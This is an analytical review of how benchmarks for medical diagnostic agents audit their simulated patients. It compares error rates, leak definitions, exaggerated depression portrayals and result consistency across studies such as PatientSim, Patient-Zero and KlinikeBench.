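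The count of zero leaks depends on the reviewers' definition of a leak as a diagnostic conclusion beyond what the patient would know on arrival. The researchers' form for extracting information about the pancreatic cancer patients has a field for a diagnosis established before admission. If a patient announced such a diagnosis, the reviewers would apparently not count it as a leak, because it comes from earlier work-up, even though the agent would have nothing left to diagnose.

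The disclosures occurred in 16 conversations with the mixed-seniority physicians, eight with MIRA and seven with the board-certified group, so they are unlikely to explain MIRA's lead. In the pancreatic cancer cases, MIRA could also get the information without asking the patient, by looking up summaries of outside scans and biopsies that a language model had extracted from the discharge letters.

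That extraction could itself leak the diagnosis. The discharge letters also describe the current hospital stay, so the language model had to leave that stay's results out of the summary. If it included a biopsy result from the current stay by mistake, MIRA would receive the diagnosis from the lookup tool, and a review of the patient's answers would not detect the error.

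## Simulated patients checked turn by turn: GPAgentBench-2K, ClinDEF, PatientSim and Patient-Zero

In the 2024 AgentClinic study, raters scored the realism of the patient and the test results on a scale of 1 to 10, without comparing the answers with the case. Later audits check the answers one turn or sentence at a time. Most of their reported error rates are between 2% and 10%. These rates can't be compared directly because the audits use different denominators and don't all count invented details as errors.

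### Two physicians and 32 encounters

*GPAgentBench-2K* tests diagnostic agents as general practitioners, using 2,428 real visit records. GPT-4o-mini plays the patient, with an assigned personality, language level, memory and degree of confusion. Test results are replayed from the records. The agent's instructions list the tests the record contains, which gives the same hint as refusing tests missing from it would.

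To audit the patient agent, the researchers took two complete encounters from each of the 16 models they had tested, one with an ordinary patient and one with a forgetful or confused patient. Two senior physicians compared every patient turn with the source record. They judged 96.9% of the turns consistent with the record and 93.8% plausible for a real patient to say.

Their instructions were stricter than those in the MIRA audit because a turn failed for containing unsupported information as well as for contradicting the record. If the invented woman with the pulmonary embolism mentioned her mother's clot, her answer would fail under these instructions but pass in the MIRA audit. An answer that left out information from the record would still pass.

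The physicians also had to mark a turn, such as a greeting, as consistent if it contained no clinical information from the record. This rule presumably also covers a confused patient's reply, such as "I'm not sure, doctor, it's all a blur". The researchers chose half of the encounters for patients who were likely to talk like that.

The results omit the number of turns, and the percentages reported per turn may be shares of encounters instead. The physicians also judged whether each patient had behaved as assigned over the whole encounter, and 28 of 32 (87.5%) had. The two per-turn figures, 96.9% and 93.8%, match 31 of 32 and 30 of 32, though this could be a coincidence. If 96.9% does mean 31 of 32 encounters, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of encounters with an error is 0.1% to 16%.

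The physicians' Cohen's κ of 0.98 doesn't settle the question, because that value is hard to get with either 32 verdicts or 320. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. With 32 verdicts and only one or two errors, a single disagreement would lower κ to 0.65 or less. With 320 turns, the most that the benchmark's ten-turn limit allows, one disagreement would lower it to about 0.95.

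### Dividing the same errors by different totals

Suppose the 32 encounters contained 256 patient turns and the physicians found an error in eight of them. The share of turns without an error would then be the published 96.9%. Suppose also that 96 of the turns had no clinical content, and that the other 160 contained 400 separate claims about the patient's health. The eight errors then give four different rates, depending on whether they are divided by the number of encounters, turns, turns with clinical content, or claims.

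| Errors divided by | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate claims | 400 | 2.0% |
| All patient turns | 256 | 3.1% |
| Turns with clinical content | 160 | 5.0% |
| Encounters, if no two errors share one | 32 | 25% |

Counting empty turns as consistent makes the patient agent look better, since it can't make a factual error in a greeting. If *f* is the share of turns without clinical content, the error rate among the remaining turns is

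reported rate / (1 − *f*).

If empty turns count toward the total, a patient agent that chats more gets a better score for the same number of mistakes. Excluding them raises a reported error rate of 3.1% to 3.9% if a fifth of the turns are empty, and to 6.2% if half are. The MIRA researchers avoided this problem by leaving such answers out of the total.

The error rate per encounter matters most for a diagnostic agent's accuracy, because one wrong answer from the simulated patient can change a diagnosis. This rate can't be calculated from the error rate per turn alone, since eight errors could be spread across eight encounters or all occur in one.

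### ClinDEF: patients without a record

*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests diagnostic agents on invented patients. A program picks a disease from a database that links diseases to symptoms, and a language model writes a case from an encyclopedia entry about the disease. Because each case is written for the test, the agent can't have memorized it. GPT-5 plays both the patient and an examiner who returns test results.

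Three practicing physicians and two doctoral researchers with clinical training each reviewed the same 200 cases, for 75 cents a case. By majority vote, 99.0% of the cases did not leak the diagnosis, and 93.5% were realistic and medically coherent. Two cases therefore failed the leak check (1.0%, interval 0.1% to 3.6%), and 13 failed the check for realism and coherence (6.5%, interval 3.5% to 10.9%).

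The coherence figure in *ClinDEF* is lower than the 96.9% in *GPAgentBench-2K*, but it is measured per case rather than per turn. Agents in *ClinDEF* took about six turns per case. If errors are independent, its 6.5% failure rate per case corresponds to about 1.1% per answer, while the 3.1% error rate per turn in *GPAgentBench-2K* would put at least one error in 17% of six-turn encounters.

The standard of comparison also differs. The reviewers' instructions included the diagnosis and the dialogue, but not the case that the language model had written. The reviewers were to judge whether the answers fit the disease's typical presentation. In one printed case, the patient is a non-smoker. If the patient agent had said that she smoked a pack a day, the reviewers could not have known that this was wrong.

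Judging answers against the typical presentation could even favor replacing a patient's unusual findings with typical ones. If a patient with sepsis really had a normal white cell count, a reviewer with only a textbook might object to the normal count and accept a raised one. A reviewer with the patient's record would see that the normal count was correct and the raised one wrong.

ClinDEF's instructions to the examiner have a similar effect, because they require any test unrelated to the disease to come back normal. Nearly every abnormal result should therefore be a clue to the diagnosis. Real patients often have abnormal results unrelated to why they came, such as high cholesterol in somebody with appendicitis.

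A believable normal result can also mislead the agent. In one printed encounter, a child had rickets, a softening of the bones usually caused by a lack of vitamin D or calcium. The agent suspected a calcium deficiency and ordered a blood calcium test. When the result came back normal, the agent dropped the idea, and it eventually gave the wrong diagnosis. Blood calcium can be normal or low in rickets, so either result would have been medically coherent, but a low one might have led the agent to the right diagnosis.

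The 99.0% figure for leaks depends on a generous definition. The reviewers were told not to count a diagnostic conclusion that a test report would naturally contain, as a pathology report often does. In another printed encounter, the diagnosis is a dislocated lens, and the examiner reports that the eye examination shows a partly dislocated lens. An eye doctor would see exactly that, so the rule is reasonable. But the figure doesn't measure how often the simulator named the disease before the agent did.

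Majority voting probably hid some errors as well. If each of the five reviewers independently had a 40% chance of noticing a subtle error, at least one would notice it 92% of the time, but three or more would notice it only 32% of the time. Tang and colleagues report only the majority's verdict. It would be useful to also report the share of cases that at least one reviewer failed, as an upper figure.

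### PatientSim: counting invented details separately

The patient agent in *PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) works from real emergency department records in MIMIC-IV. It only holds conversations and doesn't give test results. Kyung and colleagues left these out because they knew of no reliable way to generate missing results, and thought that reporting them all as normal could mislead the doctor.

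Each patient has a profile of up to 24 items, such as medicines, family history and pain level. If the doctor asks about anything else, the patient agent may make up an answer that fits the profile. The audit therefore had to separate mistakes from permitted inventions.

Gemini-2.5-Flash, acting as an LLM judge, checked each sentence in three steps. It first set aside sentences without information, such as thanks or expressions of fear. It then found the profile items each remaining sentence concerned and decided whether the sentence agreed with them or contradicted them. Finally, it checked whether the sentence added anything the profile didn't mention and, if so, rated how plausible the sentence was from 1 to 4.

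The paper calls a sentence "supported" if it concerns at least one profile item, even if it gets that item wrong. A sentence can also be both supported and unsupported. For example, "I take a blood-pressure pill, and so does my sister" mentions a recorded medicine but adds an unrecorded fact about the sister.

Kyung and colleagues had eight language models play the patient. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 6.1% of the sentences about profile items contradicted the profile. The two smallest models, with seven and eight billion parameters, contradicted it most often. Invented details were more common, appearing in 32% to 49% of sentences.

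Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in the final system, contradicted the profile in 1.9% of the sentences that concerned a profile item. These made up about 80% of its informative sentences, so roughly 1.5% of all its informative sentences were contradictions. If only contradictions count as errors, as in the MIRA audit, this patient agent would score about 98.5%. If unsupported details also count, as the instructions in *GPAgentBench-2K* require, it would score at most 61%, because 39% of its sentences contained one.

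This makes the 96.9% in *GPAgentBench-2K* hard to explain. GPT-4o-mini plays the patient in that benchmark and was also one of the eight models tested in *PatientSim*, where 43% of its sentences contained an unsupported detail. Different prompts may account for some of the gap, since *PatientSim* allowed the patient to fill in blanks. But the physicians reviewing *GPAgentBench-2K* probably also let routine denials pass. If the record doesn't mention fever and the patient says "No, no fever", most doctors wouldn't consider that an invented finding. Gemini's instructions were designed to catch as many unsupported sentences as possible, so it would probably flag the denial. An auditor could test this by having the same reviewers judge the same encounters under both sets of instructions.

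Four clinicians rated the plausibility of the final system's unsupported sentences, with three rating each sentence. The average was 3.91 out of 4, which suggests that the system rarely invents absurd details, such as a pregnancy in an 80-year-old, but plausible details can still be false.

Checking single sentences also misses vagueness. If a patient with a sharp pain in the right side of her chest says only that her chest hurts, she doesn't contradict her profile. Kyung and colleagues therefore had a language model rebuild the profile from each finished conversation, and compared it with the original on a 4-point scale. For Llama 3.3 70B, past medical history scored 3.47, but the details of the current illness scored only 3.10. They attribute the lower score to the detailed questions needed to capture symptoms fully. The doctor was also a language model, so some of the loss may come from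 its questions rather than the patient's answers.

### Patient-Zero: which designs invent less

*Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several patient agents in conversations with a doctor model instructed to trip them up. The hallucination rate in the table is how often the patient agent made up symptoms or medical history. Resistance is how often it rejected a leading question. Recall is an F1 score that combines the share of the record's key facts that came out in the conversation and how accurate they were.

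| Patient agent | Hallucination rate | Resistance | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediQ | 8.5% | 92.9% | 27.0% |
| AI Hospital | 6.7% | 86.4% | 16.7% |
| EvoPatient | 5.0% | 94.9% | 9.8% |
| Patient-Ψ | 2.0% | 88.9% | 10.1% |
| Patient-Zero, record as plain text | 4.6% | 87.7% | 15.4% |
| Patient-Zero, structured record | 2.7% | 79.9% | 14.4% |
| Patient-Zero, without the verifier | 10.5% | 69.2% | 7.9% |
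| Patient-Zero, full version | 1.8% | 97.2% | 33.3% |

The definition of the hallucination rate doesn't specify whether a human or a machine scored it. This is a serious gap because the PatientSim figures show that such a rate depends heavily on what the scorer counts as made up. A language model scored a related measure, logical consistency, by checking whether answers contradicted the record.

Two design choices seem to have lowered the rate. Storing the record as a structured list instead of a narrative reduced it from 4.6% to 2.7%. The other choice was the verifier, a copy of GPT-4.1 that compares each answer with the record and with what the patient has already said. If it finds a contradiction, the patient agent must rewrite its answer, up to three times. Removing the verifier raised the rate from 1.8% to 10.5%.

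Surprisingly, the version without the verifier did worse than the simplest version, which had only a plain-text record. The reason may be the patient agent's memory. When an answer contains a new detail that fits the record, the full version stores it and treats it as true for the rest of the conversation. Without the verifier, the memory may also store details that don't fit the record, and later answers can build on them.

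Mansouri and colleagues also check answers before release, and have the patient agent rewrite a fabricated one up to twice. VeriSim should reject even a harmless fabrication, such as the invented woman's remark about her mother's clot. Patient-Zero allows it, and has the patient give the same answer if the doctor asks again. This keeps answers consistent within an encounter, but the memory starts again from the record in each new encounter, so the patient may then describe her mother as healthy.

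The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Lai and colleagues give no counts, but the four Patient-Zero rates match 4, 6, 10 and 23 hallucinations in 220 checked answers. If that is the right total, the full version produced only two fewer hallucinations than the structured record. The 95% interval around its 1.8% rate would be 0.5% to 4.6%, which includes the rate for Patient-Ψ. The effect of removing the verifier is too large to be explained by chance.

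A patient agent can also keep its hallucination rate low by saying little. Patient-Ψ, which was built for training therapists, had a hallucination rate almost as low as that of the full version of Patient-Zero, but its recall was only 10%. An audit that reported only the hallucination rate would rank Patient-Ψ above MediQ, although MediQ conveyed far more of the record. The full version of Patient-Zero did well on both measures.

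Its perfect score on logical consistency deserves less weight. The verifier had already removed the answers it found contradictory, so a second language model checking for contradictions was unlikely to find many. The verifier also makes mistakes. In one case, it flagged a patient's report of a narrowed aortic valve as a contradiction because her record said she had no *congenital* valve disease. The narrowing can develop with age, so her answer was compatible with the record. A patient agent that has to rewrite such answers could withhold true information, which the hallucination rate wouldn't measure.

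### Trained actors

Some errors by simulated patients would be tolerable if human actors made as many. Medical schools train students with standardized patients, actors who learn a case and portray it the same way for each student. *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares patient agents' answers with those of such actors in written dialogues, using 58 cases from two Chinese training manuals. Each agent received the same questions that the doctor had asked the actor.

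GPT-4o scored the answers on eight criteria, and physicians checked a sample of 86. One criterion, case consistency, covers both contradictions and unsupported facts.

| Patient | Case consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| EasyMED | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Human actors | 96.5 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 81.1 |

These scores are ratings that GPT-4o gave on a 5-point scale, which Zhang and colleagues converted to a 100-point scale. The actors' 96.5 is an average rating between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5, not a percentage of correct answers. A few bad answers or many slightly imperfect ones could produce that average, so it can't be compared with a hallucination rate of 1.8%.

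The human score is also a doubtful baseline, because the dialogues come from manuals that teach actors how to portray a case. Editors are unlikely to have chosen examples in which the actor forgot the script. The points the actors lost may therefore reflect the judge's errors more than their own, and EasyMED's lead of less than a point on case consistency means little. An actor who had already seen many students that day would probably be less accurate than the actors in the manuals.

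EasyMED, Zhang and colleagues' patient agent, suggests another way to reduce errors. It first sorts the doctor's question into a category, such as when the symptoms began, then looks up the matching fact in the case, and finally puts that fact into a patient's words. Because the fact is selected before the language model writes the answer, the model has less opportunity to reveal or invent anything else. EasyMED scored about two points higher on case consistency than Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted to reason step by step.

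In a separate four-week experiment, three professional actors and EasyMED took turns training medical students. Zhang and colleagues measured the students' exam scores but not the actors' mistakes, which could have provided a better baseline. In *Automated Evaluation of Standardized Patients with LLMs*, Emerson, Ha and colleagues (2025) propose measures that work for both human and simulated patients. Researchers could apply such measures to recordings of ordinary teaching sessions and count the actors' contradictions and inventions by the same rules they use for patient agents.

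## Simulated psychiatric patients: the illness intended and the illness portrayed

A psychiatric patient agent supplies nearly all of the evidence for a diagnosis. Depression is diagnosed mostly from what patients say and how they behave, though blood tests can rule out a few other causes, such as an underactive thyroid. By contrast, if a patient agent gets the symptoms of a pulmonary embolism wrong, the CT scan still shows the clot. If an agent is prompted to portray mild depression but describes severe depression, the diagnostic agent is examining a severe case, even though the benchmark's answer key lists it as mild.

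This kind of error is also easier to measure in psychiatry, because thousands of real people have filled in standard symptom questionnaires and researchers can give a simulated patient the same questions.

### Depression questionnaires from people and from models

The PHQ-9 is a widely used depression questionnaire that lists nine symptoms, including low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of being better off dead. Patients mark how often each one has bothered them over the past two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total ranges from 0 to 27, with 5–9 indicating mild depression, 10–14 moderate, 15–19 moderately severe and 20 or more severe.

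Very different patients can have the same total. A patient who is sleepless, exhausted and unable to enjoy anything nearly every day, with no other symptoms, scores 9, as does a patient who has all nine symptoms on several days.

*The Average Patient* compares simulated patients with real people who have the same total score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Each of 17 language models filled it in many times, after being told in one line to answer as, for example, a person with moderately severe depression. The real answers came from 41,714 adults in a US health survey.

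At total scores from 15 to 24, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of their forms, compared with 47–60% for real people with the same totals. The models answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of the questions, compared with 10–15% for real people. Two real people's forms differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two forms from the same model.

The study's explanation is that a model gives every symptom the level it associates with the stated severity. If that level is 1 for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe, the totals will be 9, 18 and 27, and 18 is too high for the moderate band. The models' actual median totals were 12 for mild, 17 for moderate, 21 for moderately severe and 25 for severe, so only the severe patients were typically in the right band.

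The models may have scored above the mild band because "mild depression" can mean a mild case of a diagnosed disorder, and 10 is the usual PHQ-9 threshold for suspecting the disorder. To test this, the researchers removed the severity word and described only how much the patient's daily life had suffered. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 still scored above the mild band in 98% and 94% of forms, respectively. This makes the explanation less convincing, although the test assumes that the impact they described corresponds to a mild total.

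People who invent an illness seem to do it more realistically than the models do. In an earlier experiment, 39 uninjured students filled in a questionnaire on post-traumatic symptoms as if they had been injured, to get a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores, a difference small enough to be chance. For the models playing an injured student, the highest ratio was 0.37.

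### How a correct reading loses marks

The researchers then turned the questionnaire into an interview. An interviewer asked each simulated patient nine fixed questions, one per symptom, and a language model filled in the PHQ-9 from the transcript. The interviewer and the model together form an assessment agent, a diagnostic agent that judges how severe an illness is.

Some patient agents received only a severity level, while others received a real profile, meaning one survey respondent's answers to all nine questions. The table shows the range across the models that played the patient, with about 80 interviews per model in each column.

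| Assessment agent's result | Patients with a real profile | Patients with only a severity |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the intended band | 42–61% | 20–26% |
| Total within one band of it | 91–98% | 44–72% |
| Total above the intended band | 34–51% | 74–80% |
| Share of the first eight symptoms rated absent | 15–17% | 0–0.3% |

The agent rated 99–100% of the patients whose prompts asked for mild, moderate or moderately severe depression above the intended band. It couldn't rate the severe patients above theirs, because severe is the highest band. These patients made up a quarter of the total, which is why the share rated in the intended band was so close to 25%.

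These figures don't show whether the patients overplayed their illness or the agent misread them. To find out, five graduate students without clinical training rated 64 of the transcripts. They placed 35% of the severity-only patients in the intended band, and the agent placed 33% of the same patients there. All five students also found all eight symptoms in all 14 severity-only transcripts. The patients had evidently portrayed a more severe illness than their prompts asked for, so the agent lost marks for rating the illness as portrayed.

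This kind of scoring can even reward a bad agent. Suppose four patients portray the median totals from the questionnaire experiment. One agent reads each total exactly, and another reads each one four points too low.

| Severity in the prompt | Total portrayed | Exact agent | Agent that reads four points low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (5–9) | 12 | 12, marked wrong | 8, marked right |
| Moderate (10–14) | 17 | 17, marked wrong | 13, marked right |
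| Moderately severe (15–19) | 21 | 21, marked wrong | 17, marked right |
| Severe (20–27) | 25 | 25, marked right | 21, marked right |

The exact agent scores 25% and the faulty one 100%. Training an agent on these labels would teach it to underrate depression, and it might then do so in real patients.

How much exaggeration by simulated patients affects an agent's score depends on the scoring rule. The researchers also interviewed patients based on TalkDep, a published set of 12 detailed descriptions written with clinical psychologists. The agent placed only 22–62% of these patients in the severity band that matched their label, but it ranked them from least to most depressed almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.95. Exaggeration doesn't change the ranking if every patient exaggerates by a similar amount.

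*The Average Patient* recommends giving each simulated patient a real symptom profile and scoring the agent against it. This roughly doubles the share in the right band, but only to about half. Some of the remaining error comes from how the patients talk. When a profile listed a symptom on "several days", the students rated it as more frequent 75% of the time, so the patients must often have made occasional symptoms sound frequent. The agent rated these symptoms as more frequent 91% of the time on the same transcripts, so it added some exaggeration of its own.

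Real profiles also make it possible to test whether an agent recognizes absent symptoms. The agent was right about the presence or absence of 96–98% of the symptoms in these profiles, but an agent that reported every symptom as present would have scored 81%. The severity-only patients had almost every symptom, so the test couldn't distinguish between these two agents.

Newer models may be better at matching the intended severity. When GPT-5-mini reasoned before answering the questionnaire, the share of its totals in the intended band rose from 52% to 98%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved much less, reaching 69% at its highest reasoning setting and getting slightly worse at lower ones. Reasoning didn't make the simulated patients more selective in which symptoms they reported. At totals from 15 to 24, GPT-5-mini reported all nine symptoms in about 90% of forms, with or without reasoning.

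### Expert interviews as a ceiling test

Experts can also check whether a simulated patient portrays the intended illness by interviewing it and making a diagnosis. If they can't reach the recorded diagnosis, a diagnostic agent probably can't either, so the experts' score is a rough upper limit on the agent's.

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* reports such a test of PsyCPG, a method for building simulated patients from psychiatric records. PsyCPG turns each record into a life story and a list of facts. Each fact has a time frame and a rule about when the patient may reveal it, for example only in reply to a direct question. The test compared PsyCPG with plain role-play, in which the same language model received the raw record and an instruction to play the patient.

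Two psychologists each interviewed all 30 cases once, 15 in the structured version and 15 in the plain version, so that between them they covered both versions of every case. Each interview had up to 16 exchanges, and the psychologists didn't know which version they were interviewing or what the recorded diagnosis was.

The psychologists' first diagnosis matched the recorded one in 29 of 30 interviews with the structured patients and 24 of 30 with the patients simulated by plain role-play. On this evidence, an agent as good as the psychologists would score about 80% on a benchmark that used plain role-play. A reader who assumed that 100% was possible would blame the agent for the missing 20 points, even though the psychologists fell short by the same amount.

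The plain patients were harder to diagnose even though they revealed more about themselves. The psychologists flagged excessive disclosure or unrealistic self-insight in 11 of the plain interviews and three of the structured ones. They flagged artificial expression, such as talking like a clinician, in 12 of the plain interviews and two of the structured ones.

The ceiling is approximate. When a psychologist missed the diagnosis, the cause could have been a poor portrayal, a record that didn't clearly support its diagnosis, or the psychologist's mistake. An agent could also outscore the experts. If it runs on the same language model as the patient, it may recognize how that model usually portrays a disorder, which a human interviewer wouldn't know.

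Thirty cases also leave a lot of uncertainty. The exact 95% interval is 83% to 99.9% for the structured patients and 61% to 92% for the plain ones. The paired results are more informative. In five cases only the structured version led to the recorded diagnosis, and the reverse never happened. If the two designs were equally good, all five cases would favor the same design one time in 16. This suggests that the structured design is better, but a different psychologist interviewed each version, so the interviewer may explain some of the five differences.

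The study's own diagnostic agent also interviewed PsyCPG patients. It ranked the recorded diagnosis first in 83.0% of the 53 cases used during its development, but in only 60.5% of 81 held-out cases. Since 60.5% is far below the lower end of the psychologists' interval, poor portrayal probably doesn't explain most of the agent's errors. However, the psychologists' 30 cases came from a separate set. If the held-out illnesses were harder to portray, the ceiling on accuracy for those 81 cases could be well below 97%. Experts could check this by interviewing a sample of the held-out patients.

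Filtering may also have raised the scores. An automated check rejected about a third of the profiles that PsyCPG generated, including more than half of those for mood disorders. One reason for rejection was that a record contradicted a defining feature of its diagnosis. The psychologists saw only cases that had passed, even in the plain versions, which used the same 30 records. Plain role-play from unfiltered records might have scored lower than 24 out of 30.

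A simulated patient can also be easy to diagnose because it is too typical. The model that writes a PsyCPG profile is given the diagnosis and its official criteria, and it may add experiences that fit them. The psychologists flagged an unsupported clinical fact in only one structured interview, so obvious inventions were rare. But a depressed patient with every symptom on the PHQ-9, like those in *The Average Patient*, would do very well in this test. Although expert interviews can reveal patients whose illness is too unclear, finding overly typical ones requires a comparison with real people's answers.

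### Four patient designs in MentalHospital

*MentalHospital*, a benchmark built from 1,193 psychiatric records, compares four ways of building a patient agent. The simplest puts the record in the prompt. The second adds instructions on how the patient speaks and behaves, based on the doctor's recorded observations. The third stores the record by topic and retrieves only the part relevant to the current question. The full design combines the behavior instructions with the topic memory.

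The researchers put 12 questions to each of 20 patients, which gave 240 responses per design. Some questions were open, while others asked for a specific fact, such as when a symptom began. The rest had a false premise, like asking a patient who has never heard voices what the voices say.

A group of language models compared the responses with the record. Coverage is the share of the expected facts that the patient disclosed, and precision is the share of the clinical facts it stated that the record supports. The hallucination rate is how often the patient introduced unsupported symptoms, history or explanations. Three clinicians, who didn't know which design they were reading, also rated from 1 to 5 how realistic each patient was and how faithful it was to the record.

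| Patient design | Coverage | Precision | Hallucination rate | Realism, clinicians | Fidelity, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the prompt | 72.4% | 86.1% | 7.8% | 2.12 | 2.23 |
| With behavior instructions | 72.4% | 85.7% | 9.0% | 4.12 | 3.82 |
| With topic memory | 84.8% | 91.6% | 4.5% | 3.55 | 3.87 |
| With both | 88.9% | 93.3% | 3.1% | 4.17 | 4.05 |

The behavior instructions raised the clinicians' fidelity rating by 1.6 points, but coverage stayed the same, and precision and the hallucination rate got slightly worse. The clinicians may have given the patients credit for sounding right. They may also have noticed a real improvement, because a patient who avoids eye contact or speaks slowly, as the record describes, is more faithful in a way that a list of facts captures poorly. But some of the 12 questions were about such behavior, so a large improvement should have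 raised the coverage score.

Topic memory made the patients more complete and more accurate, but the full design still left out 11% of the facts that the questions were meant to bring out. One such omission can change a psychiatric diagnosis. If a patient with bipolar disorder describes the present depression but not an earlier manic episode, the interview portrays ordinary depression, and an agent that gives that diagnosis will be marked wrong even though it fits the interview.

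The hallucination rate probably understates the errors. In the full design, 6.7% of the stated facts lacked support in the record, about twice the hallucination rate. The difference may be real symptoms with the wrong details, such as insomnia described as lasting two months when the record says two years. All these figures come from just 20 patients per design, so the gap between 4.5% and 3.1% could easily be due to chance.

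*MentalHospital* also had human experts work through its encounters, which gives another estimate of the ceiling. The experts elicited 82% of the recorded interview facts, while GPT-5.5, the best language model on this measure, elicited 69%. On a 0-to-100 score for ranking the likely disorders, the experts reached 83 and GPT-5.5 reached 50. The simulated patients may account for some of the 17 points the experts lost, but they can't easily explain the 33-point gap between the experts and GPT-5.5.

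## Repeating a request and replacing the simulator

Checking each simulated answer once doesn't show whether the simulator would give the same answer again. A reviewer might accept the leg scan report for the invented woman with the pulmonary embolism, and learn only by requesting the scan again that the simulator sometimes reports a clot and sometimes reports clear veins.

There are three separate questions here, and each requires its own test.

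| Question | What the auditor changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer stay the same later in one encounter? | The point at which the agent makes the request | The encounter and the patient's condition |
| Does it stay the same in another run? | Nothing, apart from the simulator's own randomness | The source case, the conversation so far, the request, and the simulator's model, prompt and settings |
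| Does the agent's score survive a new simulator? | The simulator | The agents, cases, tools, turn limits and judge |

A simulator can do well on the first two tests and still affect the scores. If one simulator always reports a clot and another always reports clear veins, both are consistent, but an agent may diagnose the woman's embolism with the first and miss it with the second.

### The same request later in an encounter

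To test consistency within an encounter, an auditor orders the leg scan, lets the conversation continue for a few turns and orders it again. This is probably the easiest test to pass, because a language model usually has its earlier report in the conversation and can copy it. The test gets harder if the conversation is too long for the model to see all of it, or if the second order uses another name for the scan.

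Two different potassium values contradict each other only if they describe the same moment, because a real patient's level changes after treatment. The date of the woman's flight can't change, so questions about her history are easier to score.

Repeating a request can also disturb the encounter, because a language model may treat the repetition as a sign that its first answer was wrong and change it. The auditor can keep this from affecting the agent's score by copying the encounter after, say, ten turns and repeating the request only in the copy.

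The full-chain consistency grade for DiagGym measures whether a patient's results contradict each other. A simulator could pass it and still return a different result when an agent orders the same test again.

### Replaying a recorded request

A study outside medicine, *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has a good design for testing consistency between runs. It tested AI agents on software and research tasks, with a language model playing a user who sees what went wrong with the agent's work and asks for a correction. The researchers took 30 recorded messages from this simulated user, restored the exact context in which the model had written each one, and generated each message five more times. They checked all 150 new versions by hand.

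Of the 150 messages, 96.0% were correct, meaning they conveyed exactly the information the user was supposed to have at that point. All five versions were consistent at 28 of the 30 checkpoints, describing the same incident and asking for the same change. With only 30 checkpoints, the exact 95% interval for the share of inconsistent ones is wide, from 0.8% to 22%.

The same method would work for a test order. The auditor saves a full encounter, picks an order such as the leg scan, and restores everything the simulator had received when it answered, including any hidden memory. The simulator then answers the same order five times. It should run at the benchmark's usual temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies, because a lower one would hide some of the variation. A reviewer records the finding in each report and ignores differences in wording, so "thrombus in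 the left popliteal vein" and "a clot behind the left knee" count as the same result.

Five repeats will often miss an unstable answer. If the simulator reports a clot with probability *p*, the chance that all five reports agree is

*p*⁵ + (1 − *p*)⁵.

When *p* is 0.5, this probability is only 6%. When *p* is 0.9, it is 59%, so the auditor would conclude more often than not that the answer was stable. At that value, the auditor would need 29 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one report of clear veins.

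Every repeat of a recorded result, such as the woman's D-dimer, should match the source case. Some variation can be correct when the finding is synthetic, as with the leg scan. Auditors can repeat the scan order many times to measure how often the simulator reports a clot, then compare that rate with the rate in real patients.

Variation between results makes agents harder to compare, even when every result is correct. A benchmark can avoid this by storing one result and returning it every time, as *KlinikeBench* does with its prewritten study findings. If the stored result is wrong, though, every agent that orders the test gets the same wrong result.

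Medical studies that repeat an identical test order and report how often the result changes are hard to find, though some may exist. The MIRA researchers came close by rewording questions, but their test doesn't separate the effect of the new wording from the model's randomness. For HindAudit, Zhu and colleagues generated every laboratory result five times but didn't make agreement between the repeats an outcome of the audit.

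Replaying a request isolates the simulator's randomness from the agent's. In a new encounter, the agent may ask different questions before ordering the leg scan, so the simulator answers the order in a different context. Liu, Liu and colleagues also measured this combined variation by running their whole evaluation three times for two agents. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 1.0 to 4.3 points, depending on the agent and the test condition. Anyone who replaces a simulator needs a figure like this, because a three-point change in the score could also have occurred with the old simulator.

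### Eleven patient models

*PULSE-CARE*, by Dutta and colleagues (2026), is a medical audit of what happens when the patient simulator is replaced. According to a one-sentence summary by Zhu and colleagues, agents' scores changed substantially, so a score holds only for the simulator that produced it. The summary gives no numbers and doesn't describe the audit's design. Zhu and colleagues call the effect of simulators on scores and rankings "the key open question".

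*KlinikeBench* tested eight diagnostic agents on the same 50 tasks, with eleven different language models playing the patient and the same judge throughout. An agent passes a task only if it makes the right diagnosis, uses every required tool in the required way and asks about every required topic. On the full set of 333 tasks, Claude Opus 5 got 90.7% of the diagnoses right but passed only 29.4% of the tasks.

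The table shows the percentage of the 50 tasks that each agent passed. The default patient is GPT-5.4-mini, and the averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Agent | Default patient | Lowest of 11 | Highest of 11 | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 24 | 38 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 24 | 36 | 31 |
| GPT-6-astra | 30 | 26 | 34 | 30 |
| Grok-4.7 | 20 | 20 | 36 | 30 |
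| GPT-5.6-sol | 18 | 16 | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 17 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 20 | 6 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 8 | 8 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers conclude that changing the patient shifts the scores but broadly preserves the ranking. This is true for large differences. None of the bottom three agents beat any of the top four, although Gemini-3.8-flash tied with Grok-4.7 once. The order among the top four is much less stable. GPT-6-astra came first with the default patient but was not the sole leader with any of the other ten. Each of the top four ranked first, alone or tied, with at least two patients.

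The eight agents also scored lower with the default patient, averaging 19%, compared with between 23% and 26% with each of the others. Changing the patient requires new encounters, so *KlinikeBench* warns that the differences may reflect run-to-run variation as well as the simulator.

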